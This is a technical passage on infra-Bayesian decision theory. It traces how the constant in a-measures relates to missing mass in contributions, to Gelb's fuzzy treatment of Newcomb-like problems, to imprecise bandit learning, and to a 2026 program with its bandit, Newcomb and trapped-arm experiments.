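The value of f under the a-measure (αμ, 1 − α) is αμ(f) + (1 − α). The weight α scales μ, and the constant 1 − α makes up the difference between α and 1.

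Halpern and Leung's update rule also agrees with Kosoy and Appel's in this case. Suppose the agent's plan would have had utility 1 if the observation had not occurred. Let s be the probability one distribution gave the observation, and S the highest probability any member of the set gave it. The raw update gives that distribution scale s and constant 1 − s. Normalization subtracts 1 − S from the constant and divides both by S, which gives scale s/S, Halpern and Leung's weight, and constant 1 − s/S. If the plan would have had utility 0 instead, the normalized scale is s divided by the lowest probability any member gave the observation, so in Chateauneuf and Faro's terms the agent has full confidence in the distribution that gave that lowest probability.

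The correspondence is looser when the best available payoff is below 1. If M is the best payoff available on each outcome, the constant becomes 1 − αμ(M), which changes whenever the agent gains or loses an option, whereas Kosoy and Appel's constant stays the same. Kosoy remarked to Shah that minimizing regret reduces to ordinary maximin if the belief may depend on the utility function, as the constant 1 − αμ(M) does.

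Halpern and Leung also reject Chateauneuf and Faro's condition that an average of two distributions must have at least the lower of their two weights. They argue that an agent may know that one of two processes generates its observations and have no reason to give any weight to mixtures. This disagreement doesn't matter for sets of pairs, because adding averages changes no worst-case value.

### Belief or aversion to risk

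Economists disagree about what the added numbers describe. Maccheroni and colleagues take the utility function to represent the agent's attitude to risk and the cost to represent its attitude to ambiguity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the smallest cost function to represent the agent's attitude to uncertainty. For them, the distributions that have a finite cost under the largest cost function represent the uncertainty that the agent perceives, apart from limit points. Chateauneuf and Faro (2011), in *On the Confidence Preferences Model*, describe the agent's belief as a fuzzy set of distributions. They add that Walley independently had a similar idea.

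Shah leaned towards the first reading. He argued that if any concave way of valuing payoffs counts as an infradistribution, the theory can model almost any kind of risk aversion. But a belief must also reflect reality, and a single set may be unable to both do this and capture an agent's risk aversion. Appel answered that the duality between sets and worst-case values lets one interpret all risk aversion as radical uncertainty about some aspects of the environment, combined with the assumption that those aspects turn out as badly as possible.

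This is formally correct, but some of the resulting uncertainty is not about anything. The agent that values a sure payoff t at √t has infinitely many minimal points even though there is only one outcome, so its set represents an attitude to payoffs rather than uncertainty about the outcome. The strongest version of the guarantee inequality, with λ = 1/(2√t), shows only that the payoff is at least t, which the agent already knew.

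Appel's other reply concerned the bits that another agent chooses. An infra-Bayesian agent can have several credal sets as hypotheses. One may treat the odd bits as unpredictable while another treats them as favouring 1, and a sensible policy is to bet on them occasionally and stop if the bets keep losing. This works because there are many bets. For a single bet, a prior over credal sets is equivalent to another credal set, so the agent again stakes everything or nothing. Suppose the second hypothesis gives 1 a probability of 0.6. A dollar staked on 1 then gains 0.2 dollars on average under that hypothesis and loses a dollar in the worst case under the first, so the agent bets only if it assigns the second hypothesis a probability above 5/6.

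Kosoy defended assuming the worst case because it gives a learner a guarantee that assuming the best case does not. If an agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, then over a long enough future it will earn at least the payoff that goes with any hypothesis the true environment satisfies. This defence is strongest when the hypotheses are credal sets, because the environment either satisfies a credal set or does not. If other sets enter only through updates, their scales and constants record the evidence and the agent's plan, and Shah's question has an answer. If an agent simply starts with 3δ0 and δ1, the question has no answer unless the agent can say why it wants that particular guarantee. Shah said that he and Kosoy seemed to agree about the mathematics, and suggested leaving the philosophy alone for a while.

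## The constant in later work, 2021 to 2026

An agent that starts with a credal set and updates it step by step generally needs both a scale and a constant for each member. But most work on infra-Bayesianism since 2020 has dropped the separate constant. Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents that belong to the universe they reason about represents the constant as mass missing from a measure. Much of the learning theory uses plain credal sets and needs no constant. In 2026, a group of researchers returned to the original pairs of a measure and a constant and wrote a program that stores them.

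### Missing mass

Suppose the scale and the constant of an a-measure (m, b) add up to 1. The scale is m(1), so the constant is 1 − m(1), and the value of a payoff function f is

m(f) + b = m(f) + 1 − m(1) = 1 − m(1 − f)

The function 1 − f is the loss, or how far the payoff on each outcome falls short of the best possible payoff. The right-hand side contains only the measure. If m has a total mass of 0.8, the missing 0.2 adds nothing to the expected loss, which has the same effect as a constant of 0.2 or a 0.2 chance of the best payoff.

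If the scale and the constant add up to 1 at every minimal point, the agent can discard all the constants, and the worst-case value is 1 minus the highest expected loss:

E_B(f) = 1 − (highest value of m(1 − f) over the minimal points)

In every credal set, each measure's scale and constant add up to 1, because the scales are 1 and the constants are 0. A raw update preserves this sum if the agent's plan would have earned the best payoff, 1, everywhere outside the observed event. A distribution that gave the event probability s then has scale s and constant (1 − s) × 1. A later update of the same kind turns more mass into an equal amount of constant. An agent can therefore store only the measures and update by deleting the mass outside the event. To normalize, it divides every measure by the largest total mass in the set.

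In the three-colour urn, this is the case in which yellow pays 1. After "not yellow", the measures assign 1/3 to red and q to black, with 2/3 − q missing. The bet on red loses 1 if the ball is black, so its highest expected loss is 2/3 and its value is 1/3. The bet on black loses 1 if the ball is red, so its expected loss is always 1/3 and its value is 2/3. The pairs gave the same values.

The form fails if yellow pays 0.5. After normalization, a plan is then worth half its payoff on red plus the smaller of its payoff on black and 0.5. A loss of 0.5 on black doesn't lower the plan's value, but a loss of 1 on black lowers it by 0.5. With any set of measures, doubling every loss doubles the highest expected loss, so expected losses can't reproduce these values and the agent needs the constants.

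Giving up the constant also commits the agent to a particular attitude to bets. Of the three beliefs that led an agent with half a dollar to stake 0.25, only one has scales and constants that add up to 1, and under that belief the agent bets less as it gets richer.

### Contributions

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) uses measures with missing mass as its basic object. A contribution on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers add up to at most 1. A hypothesis, called a homogenous ultracontribution, is a nonempty, closed, convex set of contributions that contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The value of a loss function is its highest expected value over the set. The set is a homogenous ultradistribution if at least one member has a total mass of 1. This is the old normalization condition, because a payoff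 of 0 is worth 0 exactly when some member has no missing mass, and a payoff of 1 is always worth 1.

They state that a contribution corresponds to an a-measure whose scale and constant add up to 1. They also call the change from payoffs to losses purely notational, and report that Appel first wrote most of the proofs in terms of payoffs and converted them without much trouble. The change of sign is purely notational, but restricting the sets to contributions is a separate step that excludes some beliefs, including the one from the urn when yellow pays 0.5.

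The restriction makes signed measures unnecessary. In the 2020 theory, an agent could remove 0.3 of mass from heads without changing its worst-case values if it added 0.3 to the constant, and describing that step required a signed measure. With contributions, the same step produces a smaller contribution, and the constant rises automatically because more mass is missing. Adding every smaller contribution to the set replaces the upper completion, and the minimal points are now the largest contributions.

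Physicalism introduces a new source of missing mass. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that treats itself as part of the universe, so its hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own program. To find out what a policy would lead to, the agent keeps only the contributions concentrated on possibilities consistent with the policy, and it does not rescale what remains.

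A simplified example without the programs shows the effect. Suppose action A leads to a loss of 0.4 and action B to a loss of 0.6. An agent whose hypothesis is a single distribution thinks it will take A with probability 0.9. When it considers A, it keeps a mass of 0.9 and expects a loss of 0.36. When it considers B, it keeps a mass of 0.1 and expects a loss of 0.06. It prefers B, the worse action, because it thought B unlikely and the missing mass counts as zero loss. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about its own action, its set contains, for each action, a contribution with full mass on that action. The expected losses are then 0.4 and 0.6, and it chooses A.

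A reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough for the physicalist agent. Kosoy replied that it would not, for two reasons. First, the agent's counterfactuals are meaningless unless it has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. Second, an agent that is certain of a program's output cannot meaningfully ask whether the universe is running that program.

### Gelb's version and its sign

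Brittany Gelb uses the same sets in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part five of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence she began publishing in 2025. She defines a supracontribution as a closed, convex set of contributions that contains 0 and everything smaller than any of its members. This is equivalent to the 2021 definition, because a nonempty set that contains everything smaller than its members always contains 0. Gelb notes that people previously called these sets ultracontributions. She too works with losses and takes the highest expected value.

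The sign convention matters because the same measure can be read in opposite ways. Suppose a measure puts 0.5 on heads and 0.3 on tails, and a bet pays 1 on heads. Read as a contribution, the measure gives the bet an expected loss of 0.3, so the bet is worth 0.7. One commenter on Gelb's post had been using such measures as lower limits on probabilities. On that reading, the missing 0.2 could all belong to tails, so the bet is worth 0.5. When losses are converted back into payoffs, the constant has to be added back, or the missing mass is counted as the worst outcome instead of the best.

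Gelb describes a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution μ belongs to it to degree p, where p is the largest number up to 1 for which pμ is in the set. The members of a credal set belong to degree 1. For the coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, a distribution that gives heads a chance of 0.8 belongs to degree 0.875, since 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. If that distribution is the true one, the expected loss is at most the set's highest expected loss divided by 0.875. For a bet on tails, this bound is 0.7 / 0.875 = 0.8, which equals the true expected loss. In the 2020 notation, the same distribution could also appear at full scale with a constant of 0.1, whereas contributions record the misfit only through the scale.

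The commenter who read the missing mass the other way also observed that a contribution is the same as one of Halpern and Leung's weighted distributions, with the total mass as the weight, and asked whether the two theories are connected. As with the pairs of 2020, the two agree if the best available payoff is 1 on every outcome. A defender of infra-Bayesianism replied that the decision rules otherwise differ, and that minimizing regret fits badly with learning. An agent can keep its regret against an adversary small in bandit problems, but when its actions also change its situation, learning to do so takes an infeasible amount of data.

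### Missing mass as contradiction

The 2020 posts made the belief a function of the agent's policy to handle problems with predictors, such as counterfactual mugging. Gelb obtains this dependence from missing mass. In her version, the predictor asks for $100 on heads and pays $10,000 on tails if it foresaw that the agent would pay. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which policy the predictor foresaw. Whenever the agent acts against the foreseen policy, that branch is a logical contradiction, and Gelb deletes its mass.

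The losses are 0 for winning $10,000, 1 for losing $100, and 0.99 for no change. Each side of the coin has probability 0.5.

| Agent's policy | Policy the predictor foresaw | Loss from heads | Loss from tails | Missing mass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pay | Refuse | deleted | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Refuse | Pay | deleted | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.99 |

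The highest expected loss is 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays. Both losses occur when the prediction is correct, because the branch deleted by a wrong prediction counts as the best possible outcome. If that branch counted as the worst outcome instead, paying would have an expected loss of 0.995 when the predictor expected a refusal, and the agent would refuse.

The same construction gives the best policy in Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box and leave a second one holding $1,000. Causal decision theory, under which only an action's effects matter, recommends taking both boxes. In XOR blackmail, a blackmailer sends a letter that is truthful only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. Evidential decision theory, which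 treats the choice itself as evidence, recommends paying. Under Gelb's model, paying has an expected loss of about 0.011 and refusing 0.01, since refusing does not cause the termites.

It fails in one variant of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the full box, which earns $1 million. In the model's worst case, the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes and left the large one empty, so the agent never sees a full box and never acts against the prediction. No branch is contradictory, no mass disappears, and the agent expects an empty box whatever its policy. It can secure at most the $1,000 in the small box, so it has no reason to prefer one choice over another for the case where the large box is full.

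Gelb's remedy is to add a little noise and repeat the problem many times. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake with probability ε in each episode. Whenever this happens, an agent that takes only the full box contradicts the false prediction. After n episodes, the possibility that the predictor always foresaw the opposite has a remaining mass of (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.37 after 100 episodes and 0.007 after 500. The two policies tie with only one episode, but with enough episodes the agent's best policy is to take the full box alone.

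Gelb proves that, for any problem that meets a condition she calls pseudocausality, the best loss in the model approaches the best loss in the actual problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The condition excludes problems like the transparent one, where everything that happens under some inferior policy is also compatible with the best policy.

### Learning with credal sets alone

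Most of Gelb's sequence does not use contributions. Parts three and four use only credal sets, for mathematical simplicity. In part three, a hypothesis assigns to each policy a credal set over possible histories, and the agent has an ordinary prior over hypotheses. Part four generalizes Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. The generalized version assigns to each state and action a credal set of distributions over the next state. An agent can then merge many detailed states into one and remain agnostic about the details, while keeping a guarantee about its performance in the full process. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* also covers an algorithm that computes an optimal policy when the number of steps is finite.

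Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), makes the same choice for bandit problems. In an ordinary bandit, each arm gives a random reward from a fixed unknown distribution. Regret is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm minus the agent's expected total reward. In Kosoy's version, each arm instead has a fixed unknown credal set over outcomes, which may contain more information than the reward. Each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. Regret is relative to the best arm's worst-case expected reward, so it can be negative if the adversary doesn't always pick the worst distribution.

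Her algorithm builds on the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) method, which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and chooses the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has tried less often, so UCB is optimistic about them. The chosen arm either turns out to be as good as hoped or gives the agent information that lowers its estimate. For ordinary bandits, UCB's regret over N rounds grows roughly with the square root of N, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret for classes of credal sets that loosely resemble linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm's features. She also proves lower bounds for particular cases.

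A small example shows how optimism fits with worst-case evaluation. Suppose arm B has an expected reward of 0.5, and the agent has two hypotheses about arm A: that its expected reward lies between 0.4 and 0.7, or between 0.6 and 0.8. If A's rewards average about 0.65, neither hypothesis is refuted, because 0.65 lies in both ranges, though under the wider one the reward could later fall to 0.4. An optimistic agent acts on the hypothesis with the better worst case and chooses A. As long as this hypothesis survives, the agent's average reward is at least about 0.6. If the rewards from A settle at 0.45, the agent discards the hypothesis and moves to B. It never has to decide which distribution in a set is the true one.

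A 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy on regret in robust online decision making extends this approach beyond bandits. Each model assigns a convex set of probability distributions to each decision, and nature may choose from that set in any way, including in response to past events.

The constant is unnecessary in this work for two reasons. First, regret compares whole policies from the starting point, and the value of a whole policy already includes what it earns on every branch. Second, nature makes a fresh choice for each arm or each state and action, so the sets are rectangular. Epstein and Schneider showed that conditioning each distribution separately is dynamically consistent under this condition. An agent that observes the state can therefore plan backwards from the last step without carrying any off-history value.

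The drawback is that a single set no longer naturally represents a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin. The agent can represent it with many hypotheses, each with its own set, and assign them prior probabilities. It then has to put probabilities on the possible biases after all, or perform well under every hypothesis, as a uniform limit on regret requires.

The 2020 posts now describe their own notation as obsolete. Their crisp infradistributions are now called credal sets, and their belief functions, which assign a set to each policy, are now called laws. Later work uses losses and maxima instead of payoffs and minima. The table compares the three ways of writing a belief.

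| Members of the set | Value of an option | Where the off-history value goes | Beliefs it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a measure and a constant | Lowest payoff | Into the constant | All infradistributions |
| Contributions | Highest expected loss | Into the missing mass, if the off-history payoff is the best possible | Those with scale plus constant equal to 1 at every minimal point |
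| Probability distributions | Either | Nowhere, so the agent evaluates whole policies or uses rectangular sets | Credal sets |

### Storing the pairs in a program

Aryal and colleagues kept the original notation, with payoffs, minima and explicit constants. Their program, which they describe as the first proof of concept of its kind, has to represent infinite sets in finite memory. It therefore stores only the corners among the minimal points, which are enough to determine every worst-case value.

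Combining hypotheses can increase the number of corners, but updating cannot, because the raw update is linear and normalization shifts and scales all pairs in the same way. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, the program pools their corners, so ten hypotheses with two corners each give at most 20. If the agent has prior probabilities for the hypotheses, the program averages one corner from each, in every possible combination. The same ten hypotheses then give up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and twenty such hypotheses can give more than a million.

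Kosoy and Appel's theorem on updating a prior can avoid this by letting the agent evaluate and update each hypothesis separately and keep track of the weights. In the first example, the agent would need only 20 corners and ten weights. Aryal and colleagues instead store the agent's whole belief as a single set, which is manageable for the small problems they study.

Each measure also needs a compact form, since it covers infinitely many histories. For one arm of a bandit, the program stores the numbers of pulls and rewards, along with a list of possible reward probabilities and their weights. These numbers determine the probability of the observed history because the order of the rewards does not matter.

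### Bandits with unknown and changing odds

With a single a-measure, the infra-Bayesian agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent, as the mathematics requires. The other experiments involve cases where the two agents can choose differently.

In one comparison by Aryal and colleagues, an agent chooses between two arms whose reward chances may change at every step, in a way it knows nothing about. The chance for arm 1 always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the chance for arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. The Bayesian agents are each certain of one corner of the allowed region, and the one certain of (0.7, 0.4) always pulls arm 1. In its worst case, the chances are actually (0.3, 0.8), so its chance of reward on each pull is 0.5 lower than the better arm's. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is (0.7, 0.4),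 where its chance of reward is 0.3 lower than the better arm's.

The baseline is weak, since few Bayesians would put all their prior probability on one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the region would also recommend arm 2. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the stated limits don't supply, but not that every reasonable prior does worse. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything here either. Even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for a thousand steps, the agent still pulls arm 2, because arm 1's rewards might drop as soon as it switches. Its regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of pulls.

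### Newcomb's problem

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent may randomize, and the predictor reads its policy with an accuracy α between 0.5 (guessing) and 1. Always taking one box earns $10α on average, and always taking both earns $(11 − 10α). The two averages are equal at α = 0.55.

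In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. It earned the best possible average reward at every accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in two other problems with predictors, Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some versions of which require the agent to randomize.

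The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn, and the program doesn't update its measures. Each policy leads to known probabilities, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward from a finite list. Any agent that evaluated policies this way would do equally well, including one with no Knightian uncertainty. The result supports letting the belief depend on the policy, but it is not evidence for the constant or the worst-case rule. Gelb's model is a harder test of the theory, because there the agent does not know what the predictor foresaw and the missing mass has to rule out the wrong predictions.

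### The trapped arm

In the last experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent learns despite Knightian uncertainty. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky worlds the better arm is also a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported losses imply that the trap has a 1% chance of going off on each pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls.

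The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary prior probabilities for which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have prior probabilities for both. Some of them are greedy and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities and acting as if it were true.

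| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
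| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. Its median regret of 9.6 equals the expected loss from a single pull of the trapped arm. It quickly learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids it. The Bayesian agents that believe 99% of worlds are safe keep pulling that arm, usually until they lose 1,000. Their catastrophe rate of about 0.65 is close to 0.63, the chance that a 1% trap goes off at least once in 100 pulls.

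In mostly safe worlds, the result reverses. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6 out of a possible 40, so it pulls the worse arm almost every time. It has little chance of discovering its mistake, because it could learn that the better arm is safe only by pulling it.

How strongly this result supports worst-case reasoning depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. Pulling the better arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian who knows which arm is better will avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 0.04. The misspecified prior of 0.01 is below this threshold. A Bayesian who assigned a risky world a probability of 0.05 would start out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, even in an experiment where 99% of worlds are risky. The infra-Bayesian agent does not need to get this probability right, but it forgoes the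 gain of 0.4 per pull whenever the world is safe.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of the experiments compares the full update with one that leaves out the constant. The baselines are Bayesian agents with single distributions, for which neither the scale nor the constant matters. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the infra-Bayesian agent's behaviour in the trapped-arm problem comes from the constant and how much from taking a minimum over safe and risky worlds.

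Aryal and colleagues also simplify the constant in their implementation by setting the off-history payoffs g equal to f, the payoff function that the agent is evaluating, so a single reward function covers all histories. This is appropriate for an agent whose rewards never change. It also means that none of their tests varies the off-history payoff while keeping everything else fixed. The urn example does this by changing yellow's payoff from 0 to 1, and the resulting change in the constant is enough to reverse the agent's choice.

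Aryal and colleagues list further limits. The program handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and it uses nonnegative measures, not signed ones. The problems have no states, so an action never changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. They plan to extend the program to decisions with several steps, and some of that work has begun. They also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds, whereas the goal in the bandit theory is slower growth.
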